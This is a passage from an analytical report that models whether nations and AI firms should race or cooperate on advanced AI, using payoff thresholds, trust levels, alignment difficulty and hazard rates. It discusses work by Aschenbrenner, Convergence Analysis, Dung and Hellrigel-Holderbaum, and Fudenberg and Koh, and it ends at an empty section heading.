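The threshold rises from left to right because the alternative to racing gets worse. An evenly matched side that fully trusts its rival should cooperate at any risk above zero, since it loses nothing by the agreement and everyone is safer. If it expects the rival to cheat, it should keep racing until the risk reaches 60 per cent. Two advisers who both think the risk is 40 per cent can therefore disagree about whether to race if one trusts the rival more than the other does. At that risk, an evenly matched side should cooperate if it is at least 25 per cent confident that its rival will comply. A side with a 70 per cent chance of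 winning needs to be 55 per cent confident, and one with a 90 per cent chance needs to be 85 per cent confident.

The threshold rises from top to bottom because a stronger side gives up more by cooperating. In the Roussel model, by contrast, a leader is quicker to pause than a laggard. The results differ because the Roussel model lets a leader keep its advantage during a mutual pause, whereas the agreement here replaces a 70 or 90 per cent chance of winning with an even one. If this agreement preserved the leader's chance of winning, a leader that fully trusted its rival would accept at any risk above zero. With trust at 50 per cent, preserving that chance would lower the threshold from 42 to 32 per cent for a side with a 70 per cent chance of winning, and from 54 to 38 per cent for a side with a 90 per cent chance.

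A side that is behind, with a 30 per cent chance of winning, would choose a trusted agreement on equal terms even if racing were perfectly safe. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, uses this reasoning to explain why China might accept joint regulation of AI with the United States, because China is currently behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. The leading country is therefore the one that needs persuading to accept equal terms.

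### What a lone racer does with the extra time

The right-hand column has thresholds below 100 per cent only because a rival takes more care when it has no competitor. If holding back lowers the rival's risk by d, the threshold against a rival sure to race is 1 − d/p. With d at 0.2 and even chances (p = 0.5), the threshold is 60 per cent. With d at 0.1, it would be 80 per cent. If the rival took no extra care, racing would be better at any risk below 100 per cent, as in the blog post.

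The rival could also be the more reckless side, a common worry that Grace's article in Time describes. In that case, the right-hand column would not support pausing alone. Whether pausing alone is safer depends on how the rival would behave with nobody chasing it, which is hard to observe while both sides are racing.

A fixed reduction of 20 percentage points is also generous when the risk is low. When q is 24 per cent, the table implausibly assumes a risk of 4 per cent from a lone racer and 12 per cent from two cooperating sides. Suppose instead that a lone racer always runs three quarters of the original risk. The thresholds with trust at 50 per cent become 33, 47 and 57 per cent, instead of 24, 42 and 54. Those against a rival sure to race become 67, 74 and 78 per cent. The change most affects an evenly matched side, which now takes a chance on a doubtful agreement only when the risk is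 noticeably higher.

### How much an agreement must achieve

Nobody knows whether cooperation would halve the risk. It might remove nearly all of it, or the two sides might slow down for a year, learn little and then build much the same systems. The table below varies the assumed reduction in risk for a side that is sure its rival will comply.

| Share of the risk that remains under the agreement | Threshold at p = 0.7 | Threshold at p = 0.9 |
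|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 21% |
| A quarter | 15% | 26% |
| Half | 21% | 35% |
| Three quarters | 35% | 52% |
| Nine tenths | 57% | 73% |
| All | Never worth cooperating | Never worth cooperating |

An imperfect agreement can still be worth having. For a side with a 70 per cent chance of winning, an agreement that removes all the risk lowers the threshold by only 9 percentage points compared with one that halves it. An agreement that removes only a tenth of the risk raises the threshold by 36 points from the same baseline. At most levels of risk that people seriously propose, a leader who gives up its advantage for a token slowdown does worse than if it had raced.

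These figures also depend on how bad disaster is assumed to be. The example places it only twice as far below winning as a rival's success. If disaster were worth −9 instead of 0, the threshold for an agreement that halves the risk would fall from 21 to 2 per cent at p = 0.7. Even an agreement that removed just a tenth of the risk would be worth accepting if the risk of disaster were above about 9 per cent.

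### In which worlds extra time helps

Whether slowing down would help depends on why disaster is likely, which a single probability of disaster doesn't show. Suppose there are three possible worlds. In the first, alignment is easy, and the precautions developers take even in a race are enough. In the second, alignment is hard, so a race ends in disaster, but an agreement to slow down gives researchers enough time to solve the problem. In the third, alignment can't be achieved in the time available, and building AI ends in disaster with or without the agreement.

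The risk of racing is the probability that alignment is either hard or unachievable. Extra time changes the outcome only if alignment is hard. If alignment is easy, the leader loses its advantage without improving safety, and if it is unachievable, the extra time only delays the disaster.

Another example uses the same payoffs as the one above. Two advisers work for a side with a 70 per cent chance of winning, and both are sure that the rival would comply.

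| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 85% | 60% |
| Hard, but extra time solves it | 15% | 5% |
| Unachievable in the time available | 0% | 35% |
| Risk of disaster from racing | 15% | 40% |
| Value of racing | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Value of slowing down, then building | 0.75 | 0.49 |

Adviser B should recommend racing and adviser A should recommend cooperation, even though B is far more worried. The choice depends on how likely the hard world is relative to the easy one. With these payoffs, a side with a 70 per cent chance of winning should cooperate if the hard world is at least 13 per cent as likely as the easy world. For a side with a 90 per cent chance, the threshold rises to 27 per cent. The probability of the unachievable world doesn't affect the choice, because racing and cooperating lead to the same result there.

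B's seemingly perverse recommendation follows from the assumption that both sides will build AI when the agreement ends, whatever they have learned. Suppose instead that they would recognise a world where alignment is unachievable and refuse to build AI in it, and that the resulting status quo is worth 0.5 to each. Cooperation is then worth 0.66 to B, compared with 0.51 for racing. The more likely it is that alignment is unachievable, the more an agreement's value comes from the option of never building AI, and the less from the extra research.

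But both sides can use that option only if they can tell which world they are in. Otherwise, they would have to choose between building in all three worlds and building in none. A permanent halt would then be worth 0.5 to each adviser, slightly less than racing is worth to B and much less than it is worth to A. Good evidence about alignment difficulty is therefore valuable even if it doesn't make alignment easier.

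Distrust also matters more when holding back helps in only one world. Suppose the rival is equally likely to comply or to race, and a lone racer causes a disaster in the hard and unachievable worlds. A side with a 70 per cent chance of winning should then hold back only if the hard world is at least 60 per cent as likely as the easy one. Neither adviser's estimates meet that condition.

### How much time is available

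Whether a world counts as hard or unachievable depends on how long the delay lasts. If alignment takes five years, it is hard for two governments with a ten-year agreement but unachievable for a company with a six-month lead. Greenblatt's plans allow anything from two months to ten years for safety work.

To see what such delays could be worth, suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that alignment needs no extra time, a 10 per cent chance that it needs up to nine months, 10 per cent for nine months to three years, 15 per cent for three to ten years, and 15 per cent for more than ten years. These probabilities are invented, like the payoffs, and are not Greenblatt's.

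| Extra time from an agreement | Risk of disaster | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months | 40% | 0.45 |
| Three years | 30% | 0.53 |
| Ten years | 15% | 0.64 |

Racing carries a 50 per cent risk of disaster. It is worth 0.43 to a side with a 70 per cent chance of winning and 0.48 to a side with a 90 per cent chance. The weaker side should accept any of the agreements, while the stronger side should refuse a nine-month pause but accept a three-year one. A strong leader may therefore be right to reject a short pause on equal terms and to sign a much longer one.

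If the leader could take those nine months out of its own lead and still have a 90 per cent chance of winning, the delay would be worth 0.57 to it, more than racing. A short delay can be better than racing when the leader loses little ground, which is why people who doubt that states will cooperate still care about the size of a lead.

### Convergence Analysis's comparison of strategies

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024), published for the research group Convergence Analysis, is a more detailed attempt to match policies to circumstances. It compares three strategies according to the difficulty of alignment and the time left before transformative AI, meaning systems that could fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically important task.

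Their "strategic advantage" is a form of racing, in which the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI laboratories and tries to build aligned AI before anybody else. "Cooperative development" relies on national and international regulation to keep trustworthy developers ahead, and uses their AI to build defences against dangerous systems. A "global moratorium" slows or stops work above a certain level of capability, mainly by controlling large training runs and the supply of chips. Roughly, they favour these strategies:

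| Alignment | Under 5 years left | 5 to 20 years left | Over 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Stricter cooperative development, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

Racing looks best when alignment is easy and time is short. The race is then unlikely to end in loss of control, and the authors worry more that fast progress will give hostile states or terrorists dangerous capabilities. When alignment is very hard, they call the competition a "suicide race", in which it makes no difference who builds the technology. In the formulas above, q is then close to 100 per cent, so the values of winning and losing barely affect the result.

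Their recommendations are most divided when alignment is moderately difficult. They think a single state-backed project could devote as much effort to alignment as it wanted, which regulators could not easily require of many separate companies. But they also expect a race to push that project to cut back on safety, and to cut back more the harder alignment is. In the precipice model, which has the same tension, the outcome depends on how far ahead the project is.

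If transformative AI is more than twenty years away, they prefer cooperative development at every level of difficulty. Researchers then have time to find new methods without anyone having to enforce a halt, and governments that called for a moratorium too early might use up their political support before they needed it. If transformative AI is only a year or two away, a moratorium becomes more attractive even when alignment is easy, because society would have too little time to prepare for misuse and conflict.

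These recommendations are judgments, not calculated results. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* assumes that all three strategies are feasible in principle, and its comparison starts from someone who has no preference between them before considering difficulty and time. Its authors think a moratorium would be the hardest to bring about. Each recommendation also assumes that the difficulty of alignment is known, so a government that must choose before it knows can't simply follow the recommendation for the most likely case. Adviser A thinks alignment is probably easy, and the paper recommends racing in that case if time is short, but a 15 per cent chance that alignment is hard was enough to make cooperation the better choice.

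Uncertainty is also a reason to keep options open. The authors think a government could move from cooperative development to either of the other strategies fairly easily. They expect leaving a race to be harder, because arms races are hard to wind down and destroy the trust an agreement needs. A government that raced and then discovered alignment was hard might find its rival no longer willing to negotiate.

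They say that if AI carries at least a few per cent risk of existential catastrophe, nearly any government that cares about its citizens has reason to sign a binding treaty to halt dangerous development. Under the blog post's formula, a threshold of 3 per cent means that disaster is about 32 times as bad as winning is good. In this report's example, which treats disaster as much less bad, a risk of a few per cent would justify a treaty for a government whose country was level with its rival, but not for one with a 70 per cent chance of winning. All of these figures assume that others obey the treaty.

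They think a failed moratorium could be much worse than none. If it slowed only the most careful developers, those developers would lose the lead they needed to build defences. The example shows the same danger. At a risk of 50 per cent and a 70 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 0.43, a kept agreement 0.56 and a broken one 0.35. A side in that position needs to be at least 35 per cent confident that its rival will comply for an agreement to be better than racing.

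### Why the extra time runs out

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a detailed proposal for delaying superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for a delay until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power over more companies and countries. The group's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to do this. In that scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without their agreement.

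Alexander, who did some of the writing but isn't listed as an author, explains how the project would use the extra time. The two countries would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities until the mid-2030s, then stop at systems about as able as the best human experts. For roughly the next ten years, those systems would work on alignment inside closely guarded data centres. The plan's safety depends mainly on confining the AIs, which he thinks would be possible at that level but not with a superintelligence. The AIs would do a great deal of work that human researchers could not do alone, so a problem that looks impossible to solve in ten years of human effort might be merely hard.

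He also gives several reasons why the delay couldn't last for ever. He thinks the most serious is that the agreement might collapse. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades, but tensions over Ukraine led to the suspension of New START in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Another reason is that a country might develop AI in secret. The project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and that a country using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. But more efficient training would eventually let small, scattered computers do what now takes an enormous data centre. Other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would also continue to build up during the delay.

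For a long agreement, t has to stand for the probability that it lasts long enough, which is lower than the probability that the rival signs in good faith. If an agreement had a 5 per cent chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting two years, 60 per cent of lasting ten and 28 per cent of lasting twenty-five. With these values of t and a 70 per cent chance of winning, the formula for the example gives thresholds of 25, 38 and 54 per cent. The calculation understates the value of long agreements because it treats a collapse in the ninth year like one on the first day, even though both sides would keep the safety research they had already done. It also holds the benefit of the agreement constant, though a longer one would probably reduce the risk by more.

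People who think alignment is very hard want more time despite these dangers. *AI 2040* includes an alternative, Plan S, which would aim for a delay of more than 25 years, and one of the scenario's authors says in the online discussion that it might even be better than Plan A. A commenter who prefers Plan S suspects that the two of them really disagree about how hard alignment is. The commenter thinks researchers might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. On that view, ten years would be wasted if the two countries then built superintelligence on schedule. The commenter would use a longer delay to enhance human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do next.

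Another participant in the discussion puts the probability of extinction or lost control at 98 per cent if the leading laboratories keep advancing as they have. At that risk, holding back beats racing everywhere in the example's table, even against a rival who is certain to cheat. But this participant has little hope for Plan A either. The only alignment research they find promising is being done outside those laboratories and could take decades, so they would ban new models altogether and restrict the publication of new methods. In reply, someone raises a problem with letting American and Chinese officials share discoveries that nobody else may see. If the officials found a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, each government could run it in secret. The agreement would then survive only if both governments were so convinced of the danger that neither would build it, even while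 suspecting that the other had.

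## What winning is worth and how bad losing would be

People who agree about the risk of disaster and how far to trust a rival can still disagree about racing because they value victory and defeat differently. Both values are inputs to the models, with no justification given. Advocates of racing think victory would be worth a great deal and defeat would be terrible. If they are right, the threshold credence is higher, and a side should keep racing at a greater risk of disaster. A less valuable victory or a milder defeat would lower the threshold.

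### The case for racing

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, so that its owner could make a century's worth of military progress in less than a decade. He compares such a lead to the Gulf War, where he credits the American-led coalition with a 20 to 30 year advantage in technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 troops, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

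He expects the advantage to overcome nuclear weapons as well. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

He also thinks an authoritarian victory could be permanent, because a dictator whose robotic police and soldiers obeyed him perfectly would no longer have to fear coups and uprisings. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Washington Post columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) gives a more recent reason to think defeat would last. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, who thinks a country behind in AI might never catch up, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. In the Cold War, by contrast, the United States could make up for a shortage of missiles by building them faster.

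In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner explains his doubts about treaties by comparing two kinds of disarmament. Arms control in the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If both had agreed to keep none, a small secret programme could have given one the upper hand. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble the second case, because a few months of cheating could be decisive.

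He therefore hopes for a secure lead. A two-month lead would leave the United States no time for caution, but with a two-year lead it could pause for six months at a critical point or devote much of its computing power to alignment research. Once certain of winning, it would offer China a deal. If China accepted safety rules, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI.

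*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review on a personal blog, finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls, for example, don't fit the security response he predicted. His record on computing is some reason to take his timetable seriously, but it doesn't show that a lead in AI would win a war.

### How much the fear of defeat should count

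How bad losing would be matters only to the extent that a side distrusts its rival. Suppose winning is worth 1, disaster −9, and the status quo 0. Suppose also that if both sides race, they are equally likely to win, and the risk of disaster is the same as if only one raced. The table shows the risk of disaster above which a side should hold back.

| Value of defeat | Rival sure to hold back | 90% likely to hold back | 50% likely to hold back |
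|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| −3 | 10% | 12% | 25% |
| −9 | 10% | 15% | 40% |

Someone who thinks losing would be as bad as disaster, and that the rival is equally likely to race or hold back, should race if the risk of disaster is below 40 per cent. If inspections made the same person 90 per cent confident that the rival would hold back, that threshold would fall to 15 per cent. The people who most fear a Chinese victory therefore have the most to gain from a treaty they can verify.

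Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what the Chinese government intends, and that it might leave other countries alone. If defeat has a one in four chance of being worth −9 and is otherwise worth −1, its expected value is −3. At even odds on the rival, the threshold is then 25 per cent.

People have long disagreed about whether defeat could be as bad as the end of humanity. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk burning up the atmosphere with the first atomic test. The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues cite from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, expresses the opposite view.

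### Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four premises in the case for racing:

- Developers could build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
- A rival is already racing or is likely to start.

They begin by accepting all four, and argue that racing would still be a mistake.

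The paper points out that alignment would remove only one of several dangers. An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly could help that owner seize power. A rival might start a war to prevent AGI from being finished. Rapid change could disrupt one institution after another until society broke down, or competition could lead people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back. If each of these five dangers, including misalignment, had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 23 per cent. But the dangers aren't fully independent. According to the paper, evidence that AI will do what it is told may make misuse more likely.

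Several of these dangers need political solutions, such as laws and treaties. The authors accept that AI can help people deliberate, but argue that legislatures and institutions will still need time to adapt. A slower race would therefore leave more time for the political work, even if alignment research advanced only as fast as AI itself.

They also argue that much safety research is useful only if developers can stop. They use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the capability frontier stays within the range developers know how to handle. Tests can show that the next system will fall outside that range, but this doesn't help if competition forces the developer to build it anyway. Methods for containing untrustworthy AI have a similar weakness, because they work only up to a certain level of capability.

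Advocates of racing reply that researchers need access to advanced systems. Both sides can be right, since researchers need strong systems and enough time to study them. A developer that spends a year examining each system before building the next provides both, while a pause imposed too early would provide only time. The more a delay reduces the risk, the lower the threshold for agreeing to one.

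Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument in four payoff matrices. For each matrix, the table adds how confident a side would need to be that its rival will hold back before it should hold back too.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None is enough |
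| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None is enough |
| Doubting decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

The last step makes the biggest difference. If we applied it alone to the original payoffs, a side would need to be 67 per cent confident. So the conclusion depends heavily on how much cooperation could achieve, which the paper describes but doesn't measure.

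They also leave out the risk that a lone racer causes a disaster, and lower the payoff for danger only when both sides race. Including that risk would help their case. If we subtract 1 from every outcome in which anyone races, and keep their doubts about decisive advantage, a side should hold back at 67 per cent confidence even without the last step. None of these percentages is an estimate of the trust that real states need.

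### Whether a lead becomes dominance

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question the second premise. They think a state might need a very large lead in AI to defeat a rival, such as level 30 against level 15, whereas advocates of racing seem to imagine a level that can defeat anything weaker, including the level just below it. They cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that states can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Wars require large numbers of weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

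In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of these irrelevant. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence.

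Brose's claim that a country might never catch up depends on how quickly AI improves and what the leader does with its advantage. Suppose a laggard is six months behind. The leader's AI is nearly three times as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. In either case, the laggard reaches the leader's present level in six months unless something stops it. A lead is therefore decisive only if the leader can use those six months to do something its rival can't undo, such as disabling the rival's weapons or data centres.

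If winning might not lead to such dominance, the prize should be discounted. Suppose that winning is worth 1 if it leads to dominance and nothing otherwise, that disaster is worth −9 either way, and that the rival will certainly hold back. The threshold is then 10 per cent if dominance is certain, 5 per cent if the chance of dominance is one in two, and 2 per cent if it is one in five.

### Theft, imitation and gains for latecomers

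A rival may also be able to copy what the leader builds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level can stop a determined operation by a well-resourced state. When they wrote in 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three. Rivals can also imitate a model without breaking in, by training their own on its answers. If each advance at the frontier costs more than the last, catching up is cheaper than leading.

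Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a serious problem but concludes that the United States must secure its laboratories and keep racing. He warns that China could steal an AI that does AI research, take fewer precautions and reach superintelligence first. But until American laboratories are secure, racing gives China better systems to steal. Better security makes winning worth more and raises the threshold.

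Theft has a mixed effect on safety in the precipice model, where the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity. If theft halves a lead of 0.2 at an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls from 20 to 10 per cent. But if copying also makes losing half as bad, enmity falls to 0.5 and the safety level returns to 20 per cent.

A latecomer may gain a lot without stealing anything. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Policy article, reports that the best Chinese models are only a few months behind the American ones. It argues that Beijing judges success by how widely people and businesses use AI. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though it isn't clear what these percentages measure.

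If most of the benefit comes from using AI, a country loses less by finishing second. In the RAND example, finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 2. Raising the second figure to 6 halves the gain from racing alone, from 1.6 to 0.8. If the shared harm from racing is 3.2, a country can hold back when it is 25 per cent confident that its rival will too, instead of 50 per cent. Gains for latecomers lower the confidence needed, unless the winner can prevent the loser from using AI at all.

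### Conflict provoked by racing

A race could cause a war before anyone finishes it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways AI might weaken nuclear deterrence. Autonomous weapons could attack command systems, better intelligence could reveal where missiles and submarines are, and military use of AI could leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A race would speed up these changes and leave less time to negotiate limits on them.

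A state might also attack a rival's AI project. Suppose it values defeat at −9, expects its rival to achieve dominance with a probability of 50 per cent, and thinks that an attack has a 40 per cent chance of preventing this. Attacking would reduce its expected loss from defeat by 1.8, so it would attack if it expected to lose less than that from war. If it thought its rival had only a 10 per cent chance of dominance, the reduction would be 0.36.

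Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that states would attack: leaders may not take superintelligence seriously, cyberattacks might fail, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025). Rendall and colleagues add that a race could make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

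Even a small chance of war can substantially lower the threshold. If war is worth −6 and the other stakes are as before, a 5 per cent chance that racing provokes a war lowers the threshold from 10 to 7 per cent. If the chance of war is above 14 per cent, racing against a restrained rival isn't worthwhile even with no risk of losing control.

Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives to strike first. He proposes that the United States offer China a deal once American victory is clear, partly to avoid a last-minute attack. But China would have the most reason to attack as that moment approached, before it received any offer. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a war and then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses.

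Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose preventing a race with the threat of attack. States would sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, so nobody would gain by starting one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time, but are unsure whether it would make war less likely. If projects were defended well enough to stop sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Better algorithms and chips would also eventually make large data centres unnecessary, leaving attackers without an obvious target.

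### Whether a larger prize means a larger danger

Winning is valuable on the assumption that it would bring a decisive military advantage, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumption makes war and loss of control more dangerous. Their argument about war holds if the rival shares the assumption, even if it is wrong, so a leader could provoke an attack while pursuing an advantage that doesn't exist.

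The claim that loss of control would be more serious is less certain if the advantage came from thousands of limited systems in factories and weapons, none of which could take over alone. Even if the claim is true, greater severity doesn't necessarily lower the threshold, which depends on the ratio between the value of winning and the harm from disaster. If belief in a decisive advantage doubles both, the threshold stays the same. If someone already thinks disaster means extinction, the harm can hardly increase, so the greater value of winning raises the threshold.

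Katzke and Futerman's claim about the likelihood of losing control is therefore more important. They argue that such an advantage requires rapid progress, which would also make loss of control more likely. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 30 per cent chance of happening and gradual progress a 70 per cent chance, and that the risk of disaster is 40 per cent if progress is rapid and 10 per cent if it is gradual. The overall risk is then 19 per cent. Suppose they also think rapid progress has an 80 per cent chance of producing a decisive advantage and gradual progress a 20 per cent chance. If they assume that there will be a decisive advantage, the probability of rapid progress rises to 63 per cent and the risk of disaster to 29 per cent.

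If disaster is three times as bad as winning is good, racing against a restrained rival is worth it only when the risk of disaster is below 25 per cent. Someone who counted the prize from a decisive advantage but used the overall risk of 19 per cent would race. But in the cases where that prize exists, the risk is 29 per cent, so racing isn't worth it. Someone who already expected rapid progress, as Aschenbrenner does, doesn't need to make this adjustment, because their estimate of the risk should already include the added danger.

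A state might instead gain a decisive advantage gradually, though Katzke and Futerman consider this less likely. Tight security and limits on chip exports might stop rivals from keeping up, but a slow and visible lead would still give them time to attack. The gradual route therefore reduces the danger of losing control and increases the danger of war.

Katzke and Futerman's warning that a leader faces either theft or attack is a strong objection to the idea of a safe and lasting lead. But we shouldn't count both risks fully, because the easier theft is, the less reason a rival has to start a war.

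### What delay costs

Holding back also has a downside even if no rival takes advantage of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that aligned AI could speed up economic growth, cure diseases and slow ageing, and that people would benefit from having these things sooner. This harm of delay is missing from the example in which a side with even chances should accept a trusted agreement at any risk above zero.

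Suppose that safe AI is worth 1 to everyone, whoever builds it, and that a delay halves the risk of disaster but loses a share, c, of the benefits. If disaster is worth −D, delay is better than racing when the risk is above

2c/(1 + D + c).

| Share of benefits lost | Disaster as bad as success is good | Disaster nine times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 26% | 6% |

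The benefits lost to delay always raise the threshold, but they matter much less to someone who thinks disaster would be far worse than success would be good. The loss also varies from person to person. A seriously ill person who needs a new treatment soon may lose most of the benefits to a ten-year delay, while a healthy child may lose few.

The benefits lost to a delay also depend on what an agreement forbids. Katzke and Futerman want to restrict only projects aimed at superintelligence, and think inspectors could distinguish these from most civilian work. Companies could then keep using existing AI to develop medicines and improve productivity during the delay. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a race could draw resources away from medical research and into military AI, so racing could delay some of the benefits too.

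## Races in which each side can change speed and watch the other

Most of the models so far give each side a single choice, made before it sees what its rival does. Real developers can slow down and speed up again, safety research advances while they work, and each side reacts to what it learns about the other. A side that can react has less to fear from slowing down, because it can start racing again if its rival cheats. But this protection depends on how accurately it can track its rival's progress, so a rival that can hide its progress has a new way to cheat.

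### When pacing is worth more than racing

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger until the more capable firm passes the threshold. Disaster then arrives at a rate called the hazard, which may rise as that firm moves further past the threshold.

Until disaster strikes, a firm with capability A₁ earns profit at the rate

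exp(αA₁ − βA₂),

where A₂ is its rival's capability. Racing makes a firm's own profit grow at rate α, while a racing rival shrinks it at the smaller rate β. If both race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both pace, moving at speed g along the threshold, profit grows at only g(α − β), but they run no risk.

Suppose the hazard is a constant, λ, everywhere above the threshold. Two firms that race instead of pacing gain (1 − g)(α − β) in growth, but risk losing everything at rate λ. Both do better by pacing if λ is above (1 − g)(α − β).

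A leader whose rival always races gets less from slowing down. It gives up growth of (1 − g)α, and its rival's progress reduces its profit as much as before. Even a short spell of pacing is worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, which is what each firm gains when the other slows down.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | What is stable |
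|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold as valuable as it is under the changing hazard. Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like an assurance game, because both would prefer to pace but neither can achieve that by slowing down alone.

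The rates in this example are very high, since a firm that advanced one unit alone would multiply its profit by more than seven. In a slower example, calculated for this report, time is in years, α is 0.5, β is 0.3, g is 0.5, and firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year. The cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.25, which correspond to about a 10 and a 22 per cent chance of disaster in a year of racing at constant hazard.

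Faster safety research favours pacing, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the slower example, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.1. More patient firms are also more willing to pace when the hazard rises during a race, because they care more about the dangerous later stages. But Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain stable even when safety research is almost as fast as development, if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily. The frontier then moves ahead of the threshold so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up.

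### When a leader waits for its rival

If one firm is ahead, the pacing strategy has the laggard race until it catches up, while the leader decides whether to let it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts at the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the leader slows to that speed, the laggard catches up after 0.2 units of time. Both firms then keep to the threshold, and neither has taken any risk.

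The leader slows down only because it expects the laggard to stop racing after catching up. If the laggard would keep racing, the same slowdown would bring the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. That difference of less than 2 per cent is enough to make the leader race, and the two firms would then race until disaster struck.

Safe pacing in this model requires the leader to give up its whole lead. The laggard's sprint does no harm because the danger depends only on the more capable firm. The laggard also has good reason to sprint, since a smaller gap makes the leader more willing to wait. A government that wanted to stay ahead for its own sake would find giving up its lead much harder to accept than a firm that cares only about profit. A tie would technically meet Amodei's condition that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the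 United States, but it would leave no margin for error.

Pausing is less attractive once the frontier has passed the threshold, because it stops profits from growing but doesn't immediately end the danger. In the slower example above, with a constant hazard of 0.15, tied firms would pause to let safety catch up if that took no more than about a year. Otherwise, they would keep racing. At a hazard of 0.3, the limit would be about 2.3 years.

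A hazard of 0.3 is high enough to rule out all-out racing between firms that start at the threshold. The same firms would race if they started far enough beyond it, because pacing would mean giving up years of growth for safety they might not survive long enough to benefit from.

A leader may also race for a while and then wait. This can be worthwhile when the hazard rises gradually, because the first steps past the threshold carry little danger and a larger lead brings extra profit until the laggard catches up. When the hazard is constant, a leader beyond the threshold either waits immediately or races forever.

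Firms can also sustain pacing with a threat. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both firms pace until one departs from the plan, and then both race from then on. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain permanent pacing if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff and pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. The threat takes effect immediately here because each firm always knows the other's capability.

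### How long progress can stay hidden

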